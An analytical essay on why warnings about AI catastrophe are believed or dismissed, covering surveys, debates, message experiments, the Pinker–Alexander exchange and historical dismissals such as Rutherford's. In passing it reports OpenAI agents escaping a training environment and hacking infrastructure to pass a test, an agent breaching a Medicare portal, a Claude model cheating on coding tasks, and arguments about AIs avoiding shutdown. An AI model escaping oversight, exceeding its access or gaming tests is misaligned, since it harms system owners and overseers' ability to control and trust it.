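Campaigners often blame ridicule when warnings aren't believed. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* describes people laughing on camera the first time someone raised the subject at the White House. In the comments on *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI*, one reader recalls finding the arguments for doom convincing and having no good answer to them, but rejecting the conclusion because it "just sounded silly". That reaction can be reasonable, since most predictions of the end of the world that sound silly are wrong, and a person who can't refute a clever argument may still have good reason to distrust it.

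These anecdotes don't show how common the reaction is, but a 2023 survey gives some idea. In May of that year, hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 1,101 Americans and sorted the written reasons of the 342 who disagreed. People could give more than one reason.

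| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

Only about ten people mentioned science fiction, but more probably found the idea of AI causing extinction absurd. Many who wrote that it wouldn't happen gave no argument, and someone who simply found the idea silly might answer the same way. Rethink Priorities adds that people may not know their real reasons.

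The most common objection was about priorities. Many people compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as the statement had invited them to do, and one wrote that it was "not nuclear war bad". Climate change also came up often, and respondents younger than the median age were more likely than older ones to put other problems first (43% against 28%). Some of these respondents may have thought AI was dangerous and disagreed only with the comparison. To one respondent, the statement seemed like another false alarm. This person had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed.

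### The Munk Debate

At a Munk Debate in Canada on 22 June 2023, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, and 92% said they might change their minds.

The voting system broke down at the end of the debate, so the organisers asked for votes by email. Von Wendt (2023) reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the organisers first announced that support had fallen to 61%, then corrected this to 64%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

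The three-point swing is the difference between the shares of the audience who moved each way. Munk Debates (2023) misreads it in a separate notice, which states that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions. The swing would have been the same if 20% had moved towards LeCun and Mitchell and 17% towards Bengio and Tegmark.

The swing also doesn't show that the reassuring side was more persuasive. Bengio and Tegmark began with twice as many supporters, so they had twice as many to lose. If each side had persuaded one in ten of the other side's supporters, Bengio and Tegmark would have lost 6.7 points, gained 3.3 and finished at 63.6%, almost exactly the final tally. Nobody may have changed their mind at all. If 44% of those who saw a threat had answered the email, and 50% of those who didn't, the result would also have been 64%.

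Even a reliable vote could not have separated the effect of the message from the effect of the speakers. Von Wendt, who was already worried about AI, thought LeCun and Mitchell had much weaker arguments but came across well. He guessed that Mitchell's blunt dismissal had made LeCun look moderate. A commenter on his post thought LeCun and Mitchell had the best points, but moved towards Bengio's view because the others had told him nothing new.

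Audiences for the same debate can also disagree with each other. According to VICE's *How to turn people cynical about artificial intelligence*, the sceptics won an earlier debate on AI, with 59% of the people in the room voting for their motion and 30% against. Only 40% of online voters supported it.

### Experiments on messages about AI

Randomised experiments can avoid some of these problems. Hoes and Gilardi ran three in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some people read five news headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

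In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effect was less certain on a ten-point scale. They found no consistent sign that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as some critics say it does. In the second experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but the difference disappeared in the third. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

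A few headlines can raise concern about AI catastrophe, at least for a few minutes. Weaker studies have found similar effects. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of participants said they had become moderately or much more concerned after reading a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, though people who have just read a warning may say this to be agreeable.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard study mentioned earlier, has the advantage of comparing the same 89 people's estimates before and after the event. Kestin and Soares report that the group's average probability of catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. However, the audience had chosen to come, and Soares, who co-wrote the study, was the speaker.

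Most of these people heard no opposing arguments. In an experiment by AI Impacts, about 570 people read arguments that AI is an existential risk, and some also saw counterarguments. This report's only source for the experiment is an AI-written summary, PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. People who saw the counterarguments lowered their estimates of the risk more often than they raised them. Without counterarguments, people were slightly more likely to raise their estimates, and the average increase was only 1.3%. Answers also varied depending on whether people used a slider, a text box or buttons.

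This is the best sign that reassurance can cancel out a warning, but the effects seem to be small. At Harvard the moderator raised counterarguments, for example that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience still became more worried, but Soares was there to answer him. Perhaps whichever side replies to the other has the advantage, but nobody has varied the order to find out.

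People can believe a warning without acting on it, and warnings of extinction are poor at moving people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people. In the summer of 2026, the political research firm Engagious tested combinations of these themes in focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who rated the messages moment by moment. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and privacy, then describing a recent case in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then raising future catastrophe. Focus groups are small, though, and people may like a message without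 believing it.

### Specialists and officials

Specialists seem harder to alarm than the public. Field gave AI experts one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings, including Stuart Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large effect.

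Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. That may be because they respected him as a well-known computer scientist or because his piece was better, and the experiment can't separate the two. One expert complained that the reading contained no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization". Of the ten people at Harvard who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

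An expert who has thought about a question for years has good reason not to change her mind after five minutes' reading. She may also have reasons to prefer reassurance. In an interview that PauseAI quotes, Bengio says it is hard for someone's ego to accept that decades of their work might be dangerous, and that he hadn't wanted to think about it much. But Field didn't give anyone an argument dismissing the risk to read, so his results can't show whether experts would have found one more convincing than Russell's warning.

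In 2023, officials heard both warnings and reassurance from respectable sources. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that existential risk was on the agenda at the White House and 10 Downing Street. Meanwhile, the editors of *Nature* were urging people to stop talking about AI doomsday. Surveys of officials' opinions, such as *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, which covers 2022 and 2023, don't show which speakers persuaded them.

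There is little evidence that the public believes dismissals more than warnings. People believe ordinary warnings more readily than reassurance, and warnings about AI raise their concern slightly when nobody rebuts them. The evidence on specialists is too thin to support a conclusion, and these studies provide no evidence about officials or investors.

None of the experiments tested the charge directly. A researcher could do so by presenting a fictional expert who tells some people that AI catastrophe is likely enough to call for action and tells others that it isn't worth worrying about, with the same credentials, confidence and amount of argument each time. She would then ask people how competent the expert seemed and measure how much their own estimates had changed. To learn whether complacency affects policy, she would need to recruit legislators and their staff as well as members of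 the public.

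## What are the common dismissals of AI catastrophe, and how good are they?

Listeners who don't want to rely on a speaker's manner can look at his reasons. Some dismissals of AI catastrophe give an argument they can check, such as that people will have time to correct a dangerous AI. Others compare the worry to science fiction or religion, or question the motives of people who raise it. Many do both. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, point out that such scepticism is common in the media but that academics have rarely examined it rigorously.

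### Is intelligence a single quantity?

In autumn 2026 two well-known writers argued about the risk of AI catastrophe. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, had doubted stories of AI doom since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, arguing that debates with an audience vote reward clever put-downs and that the result depends on who attends. He defended his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander counted four arguments in the letter and answered them in order.

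Pinker's first argument was that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity, running from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that if the improvement continues, some later model will be more intelligent than people. He cited Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's finding that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores. He also recalled a 2017 spoof paper which argued that machines could never be larger than humans because size, like intelligence, has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

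The cruise ship example is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent than a human" is meaningless. The 80% figure is less persuasive. Developers train each generation of models with more data and computing power, so most scores rise together, much as reading and running both improve between the ages of six and sixteen. That doesn't guarantee that the next generation will improve at everything. The figure also doesn't address Pinker's point about experiments. A machine can't work out exactly how a new virus would spread by thought alone, and having to run tests would slow the machine down and might expose it. But it wouldn't have to know everything to overpower people.

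Alexander also went through Pinker's earlier predictions. According to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, in 2022 Pinker and the AI critic Gary Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, and Alexander by its abilities. Marcus had noticed that models like GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would solve such problems, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 solved them easily. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI still couldn't tell that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would improve exponentially.

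Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated language models, according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a report on his letter by the Chinese news site IT之家. That mistake is a good reason to give less weight to his view of what AI won't be able to do, but it matters less for his other arguments, which would apply even to a very capable machine.

### Would a tool want anything?

IT之家 reports that Pinker also argued that doomsday scenarios rest on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate. His main example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips. He objects that the story assumes a machine would pursue one goal to the point of madness. In the 2022 debate he mocked the idea that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination".

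Readers who commented on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* thought Pinker had missed the argument from instrumental convergence. On this argument, very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, so a machine could seek power without valuing it for its own sake. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a version of the argument in a CNN story that Scripps News carried in September 2026. He said that if escaped AIs had any goal that more computers would help them achieve, and didn't care about people, they would by default make the world uninhabitable for people.

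An incident in July 2026 supports the first half of this argument. Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI agents escaped from a training environment, coordinated in ways the company hadn't anticipated, and hacked both OpenAI's infrastructure and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Big Technology, a newsletter, reports that hundreds of agents took part, in pursuit of a testing goal. They broke into computers because it helped them do well on a test, so we don't need to suppose that they wanted power.

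But the agents were only trying to get test answers, which is far less extreme than taking over the world. A system that uses some improper means to reach a goal won't necessarily use any means available. Pinker's objection is therefore strongest against the paperclip maximiser and weakest against the general claim that an AI can do serious harm without malice.

Some critics accept that AI will have drives but argue that developers can choose them. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book by the founders of the AI company Mechanize, makes this case. The book compares AI training to evolution, which shaped people to reproduce and ended up with people who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could only adjust genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life, whereas AI training directly adjusts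 every connection in the network. They think training is more like an upbringing, and that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will almost certainly condemn it too.

This is a real weakness in the evolution analogy, but training strengthens whatever scores well, which may not be what the developer wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a Claude model that regularly cheated on coding tasks. If the model was rewarded for passing the tests, it learned exactly what its training taught and still cheated. Barnett and colleagues count this kind of behaviour among the most plausible future risks, but see a huge gap between it and human extinction.

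### Will there be chances to intervene?

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that engineers will get only one try, because they can test and correct an AI only until it is powerful enough to kill everyone, and any fault left after that is fatal. Barnett and colleagues don't see why there should be such a sharp line between the two stages. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to take over the world. If AIs also spend years in this middle range, people can watch them go wrong and fix them, as they did with cars and planes. Language models became much easier to control in this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without anyone finding a general solution.

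Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur who used to worry about AI doom, makes a similar argument in an interview with Liron Shapira, *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*. He expects that bad things short of extinction will happen and that people will then stop whatever caused them, with drone strikes if necessary. Shapira, who thinks doom is likely, replied that he couldn't see anybody at the AI companies with a hand on the stop button.

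This argument works only if a warning comes in time and somebody notices it and acts. The break-in in July was such a warning, but OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told it, so the chance to respond depended on an outsider. According to Singal, OpenAI announced in November that it was withholding its latest model because of safety concerns.

The number of warnings matters less than whether people would fail to respond to them for the same reason. Suppose there are three serious warnings and people have a 70% chance of responding properly to each. If the responses are independent, the chance of failing all three times is only 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If people would fail each time for one shared reason, such as a commercial race that nobody dares to leave, the chance is close to 30%. Repeated testing also works best on visible faults. Developers patched the faults that users complained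 about, but an AI that behaved well only while people were watching would show them no faults to patch.

### Can anyone test the case for doom?

Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes risky predictions about existing AI systems, not for a demonstration of a murderous superintelligence. They complain that in their book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain away good behaviour as role-play and count bad behaviour as confirmation. The same reasoning would let someone suspect a colleague who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told CNN that scientific claims must be falsifiable to differ from religious ones.

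The complaint is fair when someone treats every observation as evidence of doom. Suppose a person thinks a model has a 10% chance of having dangerous goals, and expects a dangerous model to misbehave in 30% of tests and a safe one in 10%. If the model misbehaves in a test, she should raise her estimate to 25%, and if it behaves well, she should lower it to about 8%. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that good behaviour can be weak evidence of safety, but if bad behaviour would raise her estimate, good behaviour has to lower it at least slightly.

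People who dismiss the danger should also accept evidence against their view. Barnett and colleagues treat years of friendly chatbots as evidence of safety, so they should treat an AI's escape as evidence against it. They respond to the book's examples of AI blackmail, cheating and antisemitic rants by saying that these are human failings, not alien ones. That is evidence against the theory that AIs have alien drives, but it isn't very reassuring. As one commenter on their essay pointed out, a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too.

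The prediction that AI will never destroy humanity is no easier to test than the prediction that it will, because nobody would survive to see the first one proved wrong. Falsifiability can help people choose between theories of how AI behaves, but it gives them no reason to prefer dismissing the risk to warning about it.

Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has a doctorate in microbiology, made a more concrete objection when he told CNN that stories of AI catastrophe skip the physical steps. Designs for chemical weapons are available online, he said, yet such weapons are rare because laws and police control the supplies. He compared building a virus to assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole model. Soares answers that a superintelligence would find methods no human can imagine. He compares this to chess, where a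 beginner can predict that she will lose to a grandmaster without predicting a single move. But she knows this because grandmasters have beaten so many beginners. Nobody has that experience of superintelligence, so Soares's answer depends on his assumption about how much intelligence can achieve.

Pinker raised a related objection in 2023, in an exchange that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* quotes with approval. He described the case for doom as a chain of dubious assumptions in which each link multiplies the ignorance. Multiplying the probabilities is correct, but the result depends on how likely each step is. Six steps with an 80% chance each give 26%, which is within Alexander's range, while six with a 50% chance each give 1.6%. Each probability must also assume that the earlier steps have happened, which can raise it. For example, a machine clever enough to escape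 is more likely to be clever enough to stay hidden. If there are several routes to catastrophe, the total probability is higher than that of any one route. The reassuring story also requires several steps, since people must notice a problem, agree about it and fix it in time.

### Does worrying about extinction distract from present harms?

Marcus (2026) thinks that constant talk of the end of the world has made AI's real harms worse. His article, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, was a response to the publicity around Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September. Korman (2026) makes a sharper version of the charge in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, written after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal. He argues that the real danger from AI is mundane, and that the companies' fixation on a coming machine god makes it worse.

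As the previous section described, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that headlines about extinction make people care less about immediate harms. Korman's complaint is about the companies, which their experiments didn't cover. A security engineer who spends her week on a remote scenario has less time to fix ordinary security holes. But a company that wants to contain a superintelligence has to fix those holes too, so the two aims conflict less than he suggests.

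Even if concern about AI catastrophe does distract from other harms, that doesn't make catastrophe any less likely. The objection is about priorities, which depend on the probability, so critics who raise it need to say how likely they think extinction is. A 1% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people amounts to 83 million expected deaths, while a 0.01% chance amounts to 830,000. Someone who accepts the 1% figure but calls extinction a distraction from a harm that will kill a million people has to explain why, perhaps by arguing that no available measure would reduce the risk. Someone who believes the chance is 0.01% has a better case.

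Pinker rejects stories of AI doom but still worries about AI. IT之家 reports that he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants independent oversight, legal accountability and human control. He also says he failed to foresee how recklessly companies would release their products. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) lists him as a signer of a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, and Max Tegmark, who had argued at the Munk Debate that AI threatens human existence, also signed it. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a pastiche in Rand's voice, observes that Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and both want regulation without a ban.

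### Science fiction, religion and ridicule

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford University, told Yascha Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* that extinction by AI is a made-up risk that people know from films. He likened it to the chance that aliens might land tomorrow. Films may well explain why the idea comes to mind so easily, but that isn't evidence that extinction by AI is impossible. The comparison with aliens is also weak because several companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, while nobody is spending billions of dollars to bring aliens here. Mounk raised the possibility that AI systems might learn how to behave from the robot stories in their training data, in which case science fiction would add to the risk.

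Some critics who call superintelligence a fairy tale or science fiction also give a reason for dismissing the risk. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, claims that OpenAI and Anthropic are unable to build superintelligent AI. If that is true, it answers the immediate worry, and the fairy-tale label adds nothing. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* also starts from science fiction, then invites readers to replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and notice how much more plausible it sounds. An AI that can design a virus could design a vaccine. That is a good reason not to ban AI lightly, but a technology powerful enough to save everyone might also be able to kill everyone. The argument also assumes that people control the AI and can make the vaccine in time.

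Barnett and colleagues give three reasons, beyond its religious tone, for comparing the book to theology. It describes idealised, all-powerful beings, relies on long abstract reasoning and parables, and ends in salvation or doom. The first two reasons repeat the complaint about evidence and are only as strong as that complaint. The third is about the book's conclusion, and resembling a religious conclusion doesn't make it false.

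Ridicule gives a listener even less to check. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* told readers in September 2026 that "Autocorrect will not be exterminating humanity". The comparison to autocorrect understated what AI could do, since OpenAI's system settled the Navier–Stokes problem that same month. The essay also linked the worried researchers to Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who didn't help to create it. Most of these researchers' concerns don't depend on that idea, so someone can find it absurd and still worry about AI.

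Pinker's second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), relies partly on ridicule. It takes its title from a comic song about nuclear war and opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI releases biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker adds that its authors' most likely year, 2027, was about six weeks away. But in the passage he quotes, people die in mid-2030, so 2027 can't be the year of extinction. Any story that detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, and readers who laugh at its drones learn little about the chance of some other disaster. The authors did choose to make their case with a story, though, and its vividness can lead readers to overrate the danger as easily as to mock it.

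### When is a motive evidence?

Many people who heard the warnings of autumn 2026 suspected a sales pitch. Others thought large companies wanted rules that would shut out smaller rivals. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the real answer to the warnings is about their framing, not probabilities, because the industry has taught the public to treat its own people as the experts.

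A speaker's motive matters when the listener has only his word to go on. Suppose a listener gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance, and an insider with nothing to gain tells her that the danger is serious. If he would say so 80% of the time when it is serious and 20% of the time when it isn't, she should raise her estimate to 31%. If he profits from alarm and would say it 80% of the time either way, his statement gives her no evidence and she should stay at 10%. She has no reason to go lower, because a speaker with a bad motive may still be right.

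A speaker's motive hardly matters when others can check the argument. Nobody has to trust OpenAI to accept its Navier–Stokes proof, since a computer can verify each step. The arguments about AI catastrophe aren't proofs, but a reader can still examine the comparison with evolution without knowing who would profit from it. The same applies to arguments that dismiss the risk. Barnett and colleagues run an AI company, and say at the start of their essay that critics accuse their work of endangering the world, but this doesn't weaken their point about genes.

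*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives evidence against the sales-pitch theory. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. That makes it hard to believe that he invented the danger to sell a product, though warnings may still help his company today. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left, which makes it less likely that he was speaking out for money. Big Technology adds that warnings which prompt politicians to call for pauses make terrible marketing, though it notes that whistleblowers can gain book deals and careers.

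Alexander also claims that experts outside the AI companies are just as concerned as those inside. He cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey, whose respondents were mostly academics. The survey shows that many people with no AI product to sell are worried, but we would need a similar survey of company staff to tell whether the two groups are equally worried.

Defector's better point is that most of the people who issue these warnings keep building AI, which is a reason to doubt how firmly they believe what they say. They might answer that someone more careless would take their place, though that answer can seem self-serving. But even if they are hypocrites, their hypocrisy is almost no evidence about whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

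### A dismissal drawn from one product

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 after heavy publicity, and many users were disappointed. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the Trump administration's AI czar, said, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said the idea that AGI was imminent had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong".

GPT-5's launch was weak evidence even about the speed of progress. According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, much of the disappointment came from technical bugs and OpenAI's abrupt withdrawal of its older models, and GPT-5 still set new benchmark records. Most of the AI safety advocates interviewed for the piece had moved their forecasts slightly later over the year, which was a reasonable response to a modest surprise. Kokotajlo called the two officials' remarks "deranged and/or dishonest".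 Stuart Russell said the case for concern had never depended on AGI being close. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought that even the prospect of AGI within thirty years was reason enough for many people to work on safety.

If progress had slowed at all, it soon returned to its earlier pace. By May 2026 METR had measured a time horizon more than seven times as long as GPT-5's, and by November AI had settled two Millennium problems. Krishnan could still say that AGI hadn't arrived, and he never said how soon he meant by "imminent". Sacks's position was harder to defend, because he dismissed the whole case for danger on the basis of one poor launch. A single impressive model would be equally poor grounds for concluding that catastrophe is near.

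### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody could foresee where AI would lead, and was calm about pressing ahead. Scott Alexander replied on the blog Astral Codex Ten and accused him of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is to reason from "nobody knows what will happen" to "so it will be fine". The conclusion doesn't follow, because someone who doesn't know what will happen also doesn't know that it will be fine. Similarly, an engineer who has lost the plans of a bridge and can't inspect it has no grounds for telling drivers that it is safe.

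Cowen also made arguments that don't commit the fallacy. In Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), he accused people who fear AI of "hand-waving" about China, whose progress he thought American policy was unlikely to change much, and about open-source AI, which had already been released. Both points are about what anyone can do. If they are right, slowing down may be pointless, but the danger is no smaller.

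Big Technology calls the risk of extinction completely unquantifiable and the percentages science fiction, but it doesn't conclude that the risk is negligible. It says it would be unwise to discount the fears completely. According to Robbins, Pinker also dismisses Alexander's numbers, calling them "moods with decimal points". That objection alone wouldn't justify treating the danger as negligible, because that judgment would also be a mood. Pinker's case therefore depends on his other arguments, which concern intelligence, drives and safety engineering.

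The same rule means we can't infer "we are doomed" from "nobody knows". The engineer without plans can't announce that the bridge will collapse, either. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to making this inference when they write that a mature AI's preferences will be practically impossible to predict and also "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". If nobody can predict the preferences, it is hard to see how anyone can be so sure they will be bad.

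People who are confident of catastrophe would answer that ignorance can justify confidence. A person who has no idea which lottery ticket will win can still be almost certain that hers won't. Most possible goals leave no room for people, they argue, so an AI with an unpredictable goal will almost certainly have a deadly one. But the lottery player knows that every ticket has an equal chance, whereas developers don't pick an AI's goals at random. They train it on human writing and correct it when it misbehaves, and the dispute is about how far that narrows the range of likely goals. Barnett and colleagues point out that most conceivable motives for bringing cookies to the office aren't generous, yet people still eat the cookies. That trust comes from experience with many coworkers, though, and nobody has comparable experience with a superintelligence.

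## What does the record of past dismissals and past false alarms show?

Nobody has experience of superintelligence, so people on both sides of the debate draw on historical precedents. Those who think forecasts of AI risk are too complacent cite the eminent scientists who ruled out atomic power and aeroplanes, while their opponents point to predicted famines and computer failures that never happened.

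### Rutherford and atomic energy

In the best-known story of a mistaken dismissal, which Stuart Russell used in 2014, the physicist Ernest Rutherford said in September 1933 that atomic energy was "moonshine". Within a day, Leo Szilard had worked out how to release it.

Rutherford's words, from a speech in Leicester on 11 September 1933, survive in several versions. According to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), he said it was moonshine to think that people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The report in The Times, which Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reprints, lacks that phrase, but it shows Rutherford discussing one method, firing protons at atoms. Other newspapers left out both the phrase and this context. Two days after the speech, New Zealand's Otago Daily Times reported in *Splitting of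 the Atom* (1933) that experiments had proved the hopes of atomic energy to be moonshine.

Rutherford was right that splitting atoms with protons would use more energy than it released. Physicists in his laboratory had split lithium atoms this way, and each split released a lot of energy, but nearly all the protons missed. If a hit yielded 100 times the energy spent on one proton, but only one proton in a million hit, the experiment would return a ten-thousandth of the energy put in.

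Rutherford also made a broader claim, which turned out to be wrong, that people were unlikely ever to get commercially useful energy from the atom. The claim appears in a biography quoted in the notes to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968).

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, read about the speech in a newspaper. As he crossed a London street, he realised that an element that absorbed one neutron and released two could sustain a chain reaction. Neutrons have no electric charge, so atomic nuclei don't repel them, and each reaction would supply the neutrons for the next. After 80 doublings, one neutron would become about 10²⁴, enough to split roughly half a kilogram of uranium. But Szilard may not have had the idea within a day. According to the BBC's *A Point of View*, he told two versions of the story, and it is unclear whether he had the idea in September or October.

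Szilard also didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because he had read a novel by H. G. Wells about atomic bombs. On his blog, Nuclear Secrecy, the historian Alex Wellerstein notes that one of the reactions proposed in the patent would have absorbed energy and that others needed particles nobody had found. He thinks a physicist of the time could reasonably have taken Szilard for a crank. Scientists didn't discover the reaction Szilard needed, the splitting of uranium, until the end of 1938, a year after Rutherford's death.

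The historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy because he feared a terrible weapon. In 1916 Rutherford did say he hoped nobody would release the energy until people had learned to live in peace. But he sounds really confident in another remark, quoted by Badash and colleagues, in which he told a friend not to worry because if such a thing were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet".

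An expert can dismiss an idea while still giving it a substantial chance of being right. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts a later exchange in which a colleague asked the physicist Enrico Fermi about chain reactions and he answered "Nuts!" When pressed to explain, Fermi said they were a remote possibility, by which he meant 10%. In 2024, the median AI researcher gave the same probability for extinction or similar disempowerment.

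### Newcomb and the flying machine

Simon Newcomb's dismissal of flying machines is harder to defend. Newcomb, one of the most famous American astronomers of his day, wrote an essay on the subject in autumn 1903, after a machine built by Samuel Langley failed a trial and a few weeks before the Wright brothers flew. In the essay, which appears in his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), he considered it proven that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" could carry people long distances through the air.

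Newcomb allowed that flight might follow from some great discovery, such as a material a hundred times as strong as steel or a way to reverse gravity. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* later left out this qualification, summing up his view as a belief that the flying machine was a "mechanical absurdity". Newcomb was wrong even with the qualification, because the Wrights flew with wood, cloth and a petrol engine. Two years before their flight, in *Is the Airship Coming?*, he had predicted that the first successful flyer would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

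Newcomb's main argument was that doubling every dimension of a machine raises its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing must carry twice the load. The arithmetic is right, but lift also grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine only has to fly about 41% faster. Newcomb knew that speed helped, and wrote that a surface ten feet square could hold up a man at a few hundred feet per second. He then objected that the pilot could never slow down without falling, although people had been landing gliders since the 1890s.

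In October 1908, The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* reported that he still didn't share the public's belief in great practical progress.

### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke used both men as examples in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*. One chapter, reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017), describes a failure of nerve, in which someone has all the relevant facts and still can't see that they lead to an inescapable conclusion. Clarke's cases include Newcomb and the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell, who calculated in 1941 that a rocket would need to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the true figure at roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was faultless, but he had assumed a wasteful route and such slow acceleration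 that the rocket would burn most of its fuel working against gravity.

In a failure of imagination, the vital facts are still undiscovered, and the forecaster doesn't admit that they might exist. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints that chapter, in which Clarke gives Rutherford as an example. Clarke's other example is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn what the stars are made of. The spectroscope, which identifies chemicals by their light, soon proved him wrong.

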